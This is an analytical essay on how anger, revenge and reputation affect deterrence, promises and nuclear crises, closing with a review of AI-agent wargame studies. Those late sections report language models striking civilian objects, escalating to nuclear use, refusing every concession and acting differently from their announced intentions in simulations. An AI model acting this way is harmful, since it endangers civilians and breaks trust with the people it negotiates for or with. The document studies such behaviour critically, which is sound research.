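Promises are hard to believe for the same reason as threats. Suppose A can let B's navy use a harbor this year, in which case A loses 5 and B gains 8. In return, B promises to help defend A next year, when B would lose 6 and A would gain 15. If B keeps its promise, A gains 10 overall and B gains 2. But by next year B will already have used the harbor, so if B counts only material payoffs, it will break its promise to avoid losing 6. A foresees this and refuses, so neither gains anything.

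Guilt makes the deal possible if breaking the promise would make B feel worse by more than 6. Affection does too if B values A's welfare more than 0.4 times as much as its own, because 0.4 × 15 = 6. Gratitude could also work. Pinker, following the biologist Robert Trivers, describes it as a desire to repay a favor that depends on how much the favor helped and how much the person who did it gave up. In each case B ends up 2 better off materially, because A knows that B will repay.

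However, B has to give up 6 every time A trusts its promise, while a vengeful defender gives up nothing as long as attackers believe its threat. So emotions that support promises have to keep influencing behavior after the other side has been convinced.

Frank applied this reasoning to love by comparing marriage to renting an apartment. A landlord and tenant both settle for the best they can find, and each would lose if the other backed out as soon as something better came along, so they sign a lease that is expensive to break. Frank suggested that love served the same purpose before there were marriage laws. People do not decide to fall in love, so they cannot simply decide to stop when a more desirable partner appears.

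The evidence that people recognize such feelings is mixed. Reed and DeScioli recorded people talking before they played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, but their partners were not reliably more likely to do so. The partners may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage. Other experiments have found that smiles encourage cooperation.

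Battigalli (2025), in *Threats and Anger*, pairs guilt with promises and anger with threats, but anger can also support promises. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Promises and Punishment*, suggest that a promise raises the other person's expectations, which makes them more willing to punish the promiser for breaking it. In the harbor example, B might feel no guilt and still send help because it fears A's anger if it doesn't.

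### Revenge after a nuclear attack

The credibility problem is at its worst in nuclear war. A country that has lost its cities cannot get them back by destroying the attacker's. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, argue that people expect a second strike anyway because everyone recognizes the human drive for revenge. They distinguish revenge from negative reciprocity, a proportionate punishment meant to change the offender's behavior. On their account, anger drives negative reciprocity and leaves room for reconciliation, while hatred drives revenge, which seeks the enemy's suffering or destruction. Threats of revenge deter so well because avengers would carry them out even if doing so deterred no one.

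McDermott and colleagues support parts of this argument with other researchers' evidence. Chimpanzees and bonobos retaliate individually and in groups, which suggests that the tendency is at least five million years old. Reward centers in the brain become active when people contemplate retaliation, although in some studies most people felt worse after retaliating. In an experiment on the Arab-Israeli conflict, making people angry increased their support for compromise, while making them feel hatred reduced it. *New psychology research shows that hatred is not just intense anger* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer study that draws a similar distinction, in which anger motivates people to negotiate for better treatment and hatred motivates them to neutralize a threat.

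This is good evidence that people want revenge and look forward to it, but none of it involves anyone deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Like McCullough and colleagues, McDermott and colleagues think revenge evolved partly because it deterred enemies. They infer that revenge still deters enemies in a world with nuclear weapons, although it evolved in hunter-gatherer communities that rarely had more than 150 members. They also say few people doubt that a second strike would come, which is plausible, but they do not measure how many leaders believe this or why.

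Hatred is also an odd basis for deterrence, because people may hate a country that has not attacked them. McDermott and colleagues themselves suggest that many apparently preemptive attacks are really revenge against a victim that withheld status or other benefits. A country cannot make itself safe from an enemy with that kind of grievance just by not attacking.

The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence for their theory, because nuclear deterrence needs very little vengefulness. If an attacker would gain 10 units from attacking and lose 1,000 from retaliation, it should expect a net loss whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1 percent. We should therefore expect peace whether leaders would almost certainly take revenge or probably would not.

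Institutions could make retaliation likely without any desire for revenge. A government can issue standing orders and train missile crews to obey a valid launch order without asking whether it still serves a purpose. British prime ministers, for example, write sealed letters telling the commanders of nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister writes the letter before any attack, and will probably be dead when a commander opens it. The commander may want revenge by then, but a commander who only wanted to obey orders would also retaliate if the letter said to.

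McDermott and colleagues discuss several such measures, including authority for field commanders to fire, procedures for launching missiles before enemy warheads land, and the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for automatic retaliation. They call these measures psychologically redundant. Yet they say that leaders need not be hateful if their policy guarantees automatic, irreversible and disproportionate retaliation. If the policy is enough, the desire for revenge is only one way to make retaliation credible.

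They could reply that vengeful people designed these institutions. They claim only that the people in a state share a psychology of revenge that shows in the institutions they build, not that states are like individuals. But a government with no wish for revenge would have reason to build the same institutions. In the deterrence game, a calm defender would sign an irrevocable order before the attack to retaliate, if it could, because the order would save it 10. The institutions also don't show that governments doubted their own desire for revenge, because even a furious government needs someone left alive to give the order.

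Politicians' statements about their own intentions are evidence against the claim that revenge would be inevitable. James Callaghan, Britain's prime minister in the late 1970s, said afterwards that he would have ordered the use of nuclear weapons if it had become necessary. Denis Healey, who as defense secretary in the 1960s would have made the decision if the prime minister could not, said that he would not have retaliated. What two politicians said long after leaving office doesn't show how people would behave in a nuclear war, but the Soviet Union could not safely have assumed that either man was typical.

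Alliances offer better support for the role of emotion. McDermott and colleagues argue that threats to retaliate on behalf of an ally are hard to believe because people feel less rage over an attack on someone else. This may be why some states station small groups of troops on an ally's territory. The troops are too few to stop an invasion, but their deaths would make the public at home want revenge. Even if fighting for the ally would bring a net material loss, the desire for revenge could outweigh it. A purely calculating government might also fight, because ignoring the killing of its own soldiers would damage its reputation with every other ally. The emotional explanation would be stronger if soldiers' deaths made governments fight even when no other ally's trust was at stake.

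## When a vengeful reputation fails to keep the peace

In the deterrence game, the vengeful defender never had to take revenge, because the attacker knew it would retaliate and stayed away. That result depends on four conditions. The attacker must see that the defender is vengeful. Vengefulness must be hard for calm defenders to fake, or attackers will learn to ignore the signs of it. The defender must retaliate only against real attacks. And the attacker must be able to back down once it knows the defender is vengeful. If any of these conditions fails, a vengeful defender may end up worse off than a calm one.

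### How sure the attacker has to be

The attacker gains 10 if the defender lets the attack pass and loses 5 if the defender retaliates. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at *q*, the attacker's expected gain is 10 − 15*q*, so the attacker holds back only if *q* is above two-thirds.

A reputation that falls just short of this is worse than none. If a defender retaliates 60 percent of the time and the attacker knows it, the attacker still expects to gain 1 and so attacks. The defender loses 10 from the attack and another 2.4 on average from retaliating, while a calm defender would lose only the 10.

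The threshold also applies only if the attacker loses nothing by holding back. If it expects to lose 8 by holding back, it will attack even when retaliation is certain, because it would then lose only 5. Japan's leaders seem to have been in this position in 1941. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott note in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that these leaders knew the attack on Pearl Harbor was a tremendous risk but thought it offered their best chance of survival. General Hideki Tojo had told the prime minister that a man sometimes has to jump off a high temple veranda with his eyes closed. An American embargo had cut off most of Japan's oil, and a stronger American reputation for revenge would not have eased that shortage.

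Even an attacker with an acceptable way out must learn of the danger in time to take it. In half of the games that Dufwenberg and colleagues ran, player 1 had to grab twice to take the larger sum, and player 2 could send a message only after the first grab. Player 1 then backed down 55 percent of the time after a threat and 34 percent after any other message. Part of this gap may exist because player 2 threatened more often when punishment was cheap, but across all the games, threats were still associated with more sharing after the researchers adjusted for that. So people will often abandon an attack they have begun, at least when they lose nothing by turning back. A government whose troops have crossed a border would lose more.

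### Signs that people can fake

Frank argues that angry people are believable because the signs of anger are hard to fake. An experiment that Reed and DeScioli describe casts some doubt on this. An angry face led proposers to offer more, but it belonged to an actress who was trained to look genuinely angry and had no stake in the game. Most people may be worse at faking anger than an actress, but national leaders get a lot of practice at performing.

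Reed and DeScioli's study of smiles raises a similar doubt. They recorded whether each smile involved the muscle around the eyes, which researchers use to tell felt smiles from posed ones. Posed smiles predicted cooperation, just as felt smiles did. Partners did not respond reliably even to felt smiles, though they should have if people look for the sign that is hardest to fake.

Written threats are easier to fake than facial expressions, and players in the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues often believed them too readily. In the simpler games without messages, player 1 estimated a 41 percent chance of punishment on average, close to the 38 percent that player 2 reported planning. With messages, player 1's estimate rose to 60 percent, but player 2's plan rose only to 45 percent. When player 1 grabbed despite a threat, player 2 gave in more often than not. A defender can therefore gain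 from seeming more vengeful than they are, at least among strangers who cannot check each other's records.

But bluffing works less well when the attacker has a lot to gain. In the version of the game where punishing cost player 2 $5, player 1 could share and keep $5, or grab and get $15 if unpunished and nothing if punished. Grabbing paid more on average unless the chance of punishment was above two-thirds, just as in the deterrence game. Even in the sessions with messages, player 1 grabbed about three-quarters of the time, and player 2 punished only a fifth of the grabs. When punishing cost $1, the threshold was 53 percent, and player 1 grabbed only 15 percent of the time.

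### False alarms

Now suppose the attacker knows the defender is vengeful, but the defender sometimes mistakes an accident for an attack. Attackers would strike a calm defender half the time, so vengefulness spares the defender an average loss of 5. The defender loses 4 by retaliating mistakenly, and another 15 if the innocent victim strikes back just as hard. If such a mistake happens with probability *m*, vengefulness benefits the defender only when 19*m* is less than 5, so *m* must be below about 26 percent.

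The tolerable rate of mistakes falls quickly when attacks are rarer or weapons are more destructive. If attackers would strike a calm defender only one time in ten, vengefulness prevents 1 unit of damage on average, and it does more harm than good once mistakes exceed about 5 percent. If attackers would strike half the time but the counterblow would do 1,000 units of damage, the limit is about half of one percent.

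Mistakes also weaken deterrence because, as in the island example, it depends on how much an attack raises the chance of retaliation. The attacker holds back only if *q* − *m*, the chance of retaliation after an attack minus the chance of mistaken retaliation without one, is above two-thirds. If *m* is 26 percent, the defender has to retaliate against about 93 percent of real attacks. Once *m* exceeds one-third, even certain retaliation against real attacks won't deter the attacker.

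The Spanish-American War may have begun with a mistake of this kind. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbor, in Spanish-ruled Cuba. According to Pauly and McDermott, two presidents had tried to avoid a conflict with Spain, but the explosion so angered Congress that it chose war. President William McKinley later blamed "the inflamed state of public opinion" for preventing a peaceful solution. The cause of the explosion is still disputed, but a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover in the 1970s concluded that it probably came from inside the ship. McKinley had an interest in blaming Congress and the public, and many Americans had wanted to help the Cuban rebels before the explosion. The war also went well for the United States, which took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines. Spain was too weak to strike back hard, so the Americans did not suffer the loss of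 15 that makes mistakes so harmful in the example.

A nuclear power's counterattack could be enormous, and leaders may have only minutes to find out whether an attack is real. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States hastily set up early warning radars facing south, which made false alarms more likely. Soviet forces in Cuba also made a real attack without Moscow's permission, shooting down an American U-2 spy plane and killing the pilot. Kennedy did not retaliate, and it's hard to see how a leader certain to take revenge would have improved the outcome.

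McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, warns that the desire for vengeance may be so immediate that leaders retaliate before considering the full consequences. She expects faster weapons to make this worse by leaving less time to think. She is especially worried about leaders with few institutional constraints, who tend to choose advisers for loyalty rather than competence. Such advisers may be afraid to tell a furious leader that the radar is wrong, which would make the leaders who can most easily retaliate also the most likely to do so by mistake.

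### How one mistake becomes a feud

The victim of a mistaken retaliation sees it as an unprovoked attack. If the victim is vengeful too, it hits back. The first side believes it was only answering an attack, and now it has a second one to avenge.

With each blow, the side that strikes loses 4 and the side it hits loses 15, for a combined loss of 19. If each side answers a blow with probability *q*, a single mistaken blow leads to an average of 1/(1 − *q*) blows, including the mistaken one. That is 2 blows if *q* is 0.5 and 10 if *q* is 0.9, and the feud never ends if both sides always retaliate. Over ten blows, the two sides lose a total of 190, although what an attacker could have seized was worth only 10.

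A defender can shorten feuds by retaliating less reliably, but this weakens deterrence. Even the *q* of two-thirds needed to deter an attack results in an average of three blows for each mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 10 percent, the defender needs a *q* of about 77 percent, and the average feud grows to more than four blows.

Real feuds don't follow this arithmetic closely, because the sides run out of money or soldiers, or a third party steps in. In the model where anger depends on expectations, people also stop being outraged by attacks they have come to expect. But feuds can also be worse than the arithmetic, because people other than the leader can start them. In 1576 Philip II of Spain was bankrupt and had not paid his soldiers, and they pillaged Antwerp. Pauly and McDermott write that the massacre so enraged the people of the Low Countries that they put aside their divisions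 and united against Spain, which undid a decade of Spanish strategy. Philip could have been entirely calm and still suffered the consequences of his soldiers' anger.

### Which dispositions survive

If vengefulness benefits people only some of the time, would it spread? Economists study this question with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games* (1992). In this approach, people act on their preferences, including any taste for revenge, and those preferences become more or less common depending on the material gains or losses they bring. The same reasoning could apply to any process that selects dispositions by their results, including the training of AI systems.

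In the deterrence game, vengeful preferences spread easily if attackers can see them. Attackers leave vengeful defenders alone and attack calm ones, so vengeful defenders get 0 and calm ones get −10. Over time, calm defenders die out or learn to be vengeful.

If attackers can't see a defender's preferences, they can only go by how common vengefulness is. When fewer than two-thirds of defenders are vengeful, attackers strike everyone, and vengeful defenders lose 14 while calm ones lose 10. When more than two-thirds are vengeful, only an occasional reckless attacker strikes, so the vengeful protect the calm as well. But a vengeful victim still loses 4 more than a calm one, so the vengeful share slowly drops to two-thirds and then collapses.

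Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved much more general results in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When people can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be materially efficient. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that neither side could gain materially by changing only its own behavior. Successful deterrence meets this condition as long as nobody ever attacks, because a side that plans to retaliate loses nothing materially until it has to do so. The occasional reckless attacker makes such a difference in the example because it forces that side to retaliate.

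Most real cases lie in between, because people get some evidence of others' tempers but can be wrong. Suppose that 90 percent of vengeful defenders look angry and 10 percent of calm ones do. What happens then depends on how many vengeful defenders there are to begin with:

- If fewer than about 18 percent of defenders are vengeful, even an angry-looking defender is less than two-thirds likely to be vengeful. Attackers ignore the signs and strike everyone, and vengefulness dies out.
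- If the share is between about 18 and 95 percent, attackers avoid angry-looking defenders and strike the rest. The vengeful lose 1.4 on average and the calm lose 9, so vengefulness spreads.
- If the share is above about 95 percent, even a calm-looking defender is probably vengeful, so nobody attacks. Reckless attacks then cost the vengeful slightly more than the calm, and the share drifts back to about 95 percent.

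This population can therefore end up entirely calm or almost entirely vengeful. Friedman and Singh reached a similar conclusion in *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2009), which allows for mistakes in behavior and in reading other people. In one of their two long-run outcomes, only non-vengeful people survive and nobody gains from cooperating. In the other, vengeful and non-vengeful people both survive and share the gains.

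In the example, the protection an angry face gives also depends on how often calm people can fake it. If calm defenders could look angry 45 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the vengeful would have to make up half the population before an angry face protected anyone. A single vengeful person among calm ones does badly however angry they look, because attackers have no reason to believe the look. Vengefulness is more likely to get started in a small group whose members know each other's characters.

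### Leaders reputed to be mad

President Richard Nixon tried to gain an advantage by pretending to have an uncontrollable temper. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, said Nixon called this the madman theory. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was obsessed with communism, nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and he had his hand on the nuclear button. In October 1969 he sent eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons toward Soviet airspace. He also told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to shake his head and tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was out of control.

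The North Vietnamese did not give in. According to Pauly and McDermott, they saw Nixon as a manipulator, and his attempt to seem mad only hardened their opposition. Nguyen Co Thach, an aide to the North Vietnamese negotiator, later said that American troop withdrawals had made Nixon's stick "smaller and smaller". Pauly and McDermott add that Nixon drank heavily and probably had less control over himself than either he or the North Vietnamese believed. If they are right, the North Vietnamese recognized his act but missed his actual lack of control. Still, they cared intensely about winning and might have resisted even a president they believed was mad.

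*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) reports the first large statistical test of the madman theory, using news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. McManus later found an error in her data on relative military power, so the results here come from her correction (McManus 2020).

McManus first examined how often other states started militarized disputes with each leader's country. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were significantly more likely to become targets, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A slight reputation for madness also seemed to make disputes more likely, but by less.

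Causation could run the other way, because newspapers may call a leader mad when their own government is preparing to confront him. McManus compared each year's disputes with the previous year's reputation, but this addresses the problem only if the quarrel is new. Averaging reputations over five or ten years reduced the effect of a strong reputation but did not eliminate it. Leaving out American news sources did not eliminate it either. The small number of leaders with such a reputation is a bigger concern. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influence this result, and governments had many reasons to confront him besides his supposed madness.

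McManus then looked at 759 disputes to see whether the target responded with military action of its own. Targets resisted more often when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation for madness reduced resistance, but only when the leader's country had less than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined military power.

She suggests that the cause is a commitment problem. People may believe a madman's threats, but they have no reason to give in if he might attack them anyway. For example, suppose an attacker in the deterrence game thinks a calm leader has a 50 percent chance of retaliating and would never strike unprovoked. The attacker might think a slightly mad leader has an 80 percent chance of retaliating and a 10 percent chance of striking unprovoked, and a very mad leader 100 and 50 percent. Attacking then raises the chance of being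 struck by 50 percentage points with the calm leader, 70 with the slightly mad one and 50 with the very mad one. Only the slightly mad leader passes the two-thirds threshold and deters the attack.

A weak country's leader has an advantage here, because others don't expect the country to keep making demands once it has won. This fits McManus's results in crises, but not her results on who became a target, where a reputation for madness did more harm the weaker the leader's country was.

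These findings count against unpredictable anger more than against revenge. A perfectly vengeful defender is easy to predict because they retaliate only when attacked, and always do so. Journalists who call a leader crazy may mean his temper, his ideology or his willingness to take risks. A leader known for avenging every attack and starting none might do much better than the leaders McManus studied, though her data can't show this.

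*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) reports five survey experiments that give the madman theory somewhat more support. Perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it also did them significant damage at home, which could cancel out those advantages. An experiment can change how mad a leader seems while holding everything else fixed, so a few unusual dictators can't skew the result. But people answering a survey don't have to decide whether to trust the leader afterwards.

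### Anger and chance in nuclear crises

Schelling had another way to make a nuclear threat believable, which he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two climbers chained together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can step closer to the edge, where both might slip. Suppose they are competing for something worth 10 to one climber and 20 to the other, and each would lose 1,000 in a fall. The first will accept up to a 1 percent chance of falling and the second up to 2 percent, so the first gives way when the risk passes 1 percent. Strategists call such a contest brinkmanship.

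Pauly and McDermott argue that this leaves out the person who decides. A collision between two ships or a false radar warning doesn't start a nuclear war unless a leader responds by ordering a launch. If leaders always weighed the losses calmly, they would never give the order, and nobody would fear accidents. Pauly and McDermott think accidents are frightening because the leader may be furious, panicked or mistaken about what the enemy intended. Emotion brings chance into the crisis even though the leader still has a choice. The danger grows if officers further down can use the weapons on their own authority, because their emotions could also lead to a launch.

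Diplomats have appealed to anger in this way. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, when the United States was trying to keep Soviet troops out, the Soviet ambassador told Kissinger that people in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". Before the Gulf War of 1991, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, "the American people would demand vengeance". Iraq did not use them against the American-led forces, but it would also have had good reason to hold back if it had expected a calm, calculated response. Pauly and McDermott don't claim that these appeals worked. Their article is mainly a theory with historical illustrations, so it doesn't show how often leaders in nuclear crises have backed down because they feared an opponent's temper.

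Denis Healey's statement that he would not have retaliated is a problem for the claim that everyone expects a second strike because revenge is universal, but brinkmanship requires only a small chance that a leader would retaliate. However, the same anger could also lead to a launch after an accident. Suppose a leader's temper creates a 2 percent chance of a nuclear launch after any serious provocation, and each side would lose 1,000 in a launch. An attacker who would gain 10 from attacking then expects to lose 20 from retaliation, and holds back. But if one crisis in ten produces an accident that looks like an attack, the leader's temper also loses the leader's own country an average of 2 per crisis. If a victim loses the 10 that an attacker gains, that risk is worth taking only if attackers would otherwise have struck in more than 20 percent of crises.

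A temper half as dangerous would be almost enough to deter the same attacker, and would halve the expected loss from accidents. But nobody can adjust a leader's temper to the right level, and Pauly and McDermott think leaders are poor judges of their own. They note that people at the top of hierarchies tend to overestimate how much control they have. Since anger also makes people optimistic, two angry leaders may each escalate while underestimating the risk of war.

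Pauly and McDermott also accept the main objection to the madman theory, that a target won't give in unless it expects giving in to end the danger. They think this takes trust, which builds slowly through repeated dealings and can be lost instantly. This is awkward for their theory, because the leader has to seem unpredictable to a target that resists but reliable to one that gives in. It may still be possible. In 1962 the crisis over Cuba seemed to be slipping out of control, but Khrushchev still had enough trust in Kennedy's promise not to invade that he took the missiles home.

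## What agents without these emotions would lose and keep

An AI agent might not get angry, so an opponent could neither provoke it nor fear its anger. Suppose that agents without fear, pride or anger bargain for A and B and count only material payoffs. Then *E*, the sum of the emotional terms, is zero. This removes some causes of war but leaves those that don't depend on emotion.

### Setting the emotional terms to zero

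With *E* at zero, the bargaining range is always as wide as the combined costs of war. In the one-shot example it runs from 50 to 70, and an insult cannot shrink it. B might learn something about A's intentions from a telegram like Bismarck's, but the insult would not make fighting more attractive. B would not want revenge for an old defeat, and it would mind conceding in public only if doing so had consequences later.

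Wars that come from hidden anger disappear too. If A knows that B's agent is never angry, A can demand 70 without risking war. B then gets only 30. It could have held out for 45 if A had known it was angry.

Removing fear has mixed effects. A calm B will not attack just because fear has made the danger look greater. But the frightened, risk-averse B described earlier would have settled for 20, while a calm B insists on 30, so the range of settlements both sides would accept shrinks from 50–80 to 50–70.

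Fearon's causes of war would remain without these emotions. A still gambles when it cannot tell how much B would lose in a war. AI agents may hide more from each other than people do, because the losses an agent will accept depend on the goals its owner gave it, and the owner has reason to exaggerate the agent's toughness. In the ten-year example, B still attacks before A grows stronger. A calm agent may be more likely than a person to start this war, because starting it requires looking ahead, and aroused people in the laboratory were worse at that.

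A calm agent will also fight for its reputation when it is useful, as B did when two neighbors were waiting to take advantage of any concession. A calm A would likewise fight for a higher rank if that would bring it allies and trade. We therefore cannot use Lebow's count of motives to estimate how many wars would disappear without emotion, because some of the governments that fought for standing may have wanted it for its practical benefits.

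An agent without these emotions can still act on other people's if its instructions reflect them. If B's voters are furious and B's government tells its agent to treat punishing A as worth 22, the bargaining range disappears just as it would if the agent itself were furious.

Finally, the agent loses the protection anger gives. It becomes the calm defender in the deterrence game, so attackers will strike unless something other than anger commits it to retaliating.

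### Arkin's case for robots without anger

Anger and fear also affect how people behave once a war has begun. Soldiers who have lost friends sometimes kill prisoners in revenge, and frightened soldiers sometimes shoot people who turn out to be unarmed. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *autonomous robotic weapons could reduce civilian casualties* that robots could do better, partly because engineers can leave out the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgment or make them angry and frustrated. He adds that a robot can take risks to protect civilians, such as by holding its fire until it is sure of its target. It can also combine more information before shooting and report abuses by the human soldiers in its team.

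The usual objection to robots without anger is that they would also lack compassion and dread. A soldier may spare a prisoner out of pity, or refuse to fire on a crowd out of horror. IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* cites Peter Singer's remark that a robot would fire at a tank and at an eighty-year-old grandmother with equal indifference. It also says that a true artificial conscience is hard to imagine without emotions such as guilt and grief.

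Arkin accepts part of this. In an interview for Georgia Tech's *Giving Robots a Humane Touch* (2009), he described an "ethical adaptor" modeled on human guilt, and *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) still treats moral emotions as part of the problem to be solved. So he wants to select among emotions instead of removing them all. Guilt only partly replaces pity, though, because it usually follows the harm, while pity can stop someone from shooting.

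Which side is right depends on how often each emotion changes whether soldiers kill. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with civilians, anger and fear lead soldiers to kill 5 people whom calm soldiers would have spared, and pity leads them to spare 3 whom calm soldiers would have killed. Removing all these emotions would then save a net 2 lives. But if a commander orders a massacre, pity and horror may be the civilians' main protection. Engineers could give a robot a rule against obeying such orders, but the government that wants the massacre may also control the robot's rules.

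Simulations with large language models suggest that the absence of rage is not enough to make machines respect civilians. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models. All three chose to strike civilian objects, which violates the laws of war. Llama 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 did so 0.90 times. The models' tolerance for civilian casualties also rose as the crises went on. In human soldiers this might look like brutalization, but it could also reflect the greater severity of the later fighting. These results do not refute Arkin, because his robots would have legal limits built in and these general-purpose models did not.

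### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The best-known evidence on how AI agents behave in a nuclear crisis comes from *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. He ran a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in which two models at a time played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

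At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing. The mildest option they chose, 45 times, was a return to the positions before the crisis. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves Payne examined, a category that begins with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. After actual nuclear use, they de-escalated 18 percent of the time according to Payne's main text and 14 percent according to his appendix. The agents "are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

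Payne suggests two reasons why the taboo on using nuclear weapons had so little influence. First, the models lack human fear. He thinks intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev acted in 1962, and that images of Hiroshima still horrify people, while models reason about nuclear war in the abstract. Second, the human taboo may be weaker than it looks. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and every crisis between great powers in that time ended without anyone using them. Under enough pressure, human leaders might break the taboo too.

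A lack of fear cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model behaved very differently in different scenarios. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It presumably had no more fear in the first group than in the second, but a deadline meant that a losing side could no longer hope to recover later. The models also showed some restraint. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never launched an all-out attack, and GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose one. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's caution came from its training on human feedback. If so, training can restrain a model in some of the ways that fear restrains people, though in these games a deadline overcame much of that restraint.

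In TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, an outside expert named Zhao suggests that the models may not understand stakes as people do. This would be a different defect from lacking fear, since a leader can judge a nuclear war to be a catastrophe without being frightened. In Payne's game, a nuclear exchange wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner, and deaths were not scored.

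### What Payne's game rewarded

Payne's games are a poor test of agents without emotion, because he wrote emotional motives into the prompts. He described one leader as image-conscious and worried about appearing weak, and the other as dramatic, tolerant of risk, and concerned with prestige and his personal legacy. The two resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. When Claude, playing the second leader, wrote that looking weak "would end my personal legacy", it was repeating a concern Payne had given the character.

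Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept the same style in both roles. This is good evidence that the profiles do not explain the differences *between* models. But both leaders had reason to fear looking weak, so switching roles cannot show how the models would have behaved without that worry.

Payne's memory system added something like a grudge. Models normally saw only the opponent's last five turns. If an opponent's nuclear-level move went far beyond what it had announced, a record of the betrayal stayed visible for longer, with a salience score that fell by about 15 percent per turn. After ten turns, the score would still be about 20 percent of its original value. Payne based this on research into human memory, but he gave the models no equivalent record of promises that an opponent had kept. A model that stayed distrustful for ten turns may therefore have been responding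 sensibly to a one-sided record.

The rules also discouraged concessions. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A game could end in victory, surrender or mutual destruction, or at the turn limit, but not in a negotiated settlement. In one scenario, Payne told the models that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, he told them that giving way would cause allies to defect, much like the example where two neighbors take advantage of B. A calm player who believed these prompts would have had good reason not to concede. Since the game offered no settlement that both sides could prefer to fighting, it could not show whether emotionless agents would find one.

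The game's accidents made the results look worse. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and accidents never made a move milder. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that in two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The post notes that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons, or chose something more severe, in at most 11 percent of its actions. The 95 percent figure is high partly because it counts any game in which either side used a nuclear weapon once.

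Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in the training data instead. They argue that the literature on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings that never reach the training data. On this account, a model could imitate strategists' resolve without having their feelings or their private caution.

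League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the goals of the game matter more. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let the AI players set their own agendas and describe their own moves. The players avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in both the goals and the lack of a menu of moves, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered.

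An instruction can have this effect in the bargaining model even when *E* is zero. Suppose B's government tells its agent that only control of the whole territory counts. A peaceful share of 40 is then worth nothing to the agent, while war is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. The agent will fight rather than accept any share that A would offer. Payne's resource scenario had a similar rule, under which the side with more territory after 15 turns won everything.

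### War before anyone has done harm

In a much simpler experiment, the agents had no countries, leaders or past quarrels. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each round, two agents simultaneously chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes for them from best to worst: attacking while the other did nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked.

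All games lasted at most ten rounds, but in the baseline version the agents did not know this. Three other versions added a third agent, revealed that there would be exactly ten rounds, or let the agents send public messages. Each version had 80 games.

| Version | Games ending in war | Wars that began in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Third agent | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Known end date | 100% | 60 of 80 |
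| Public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

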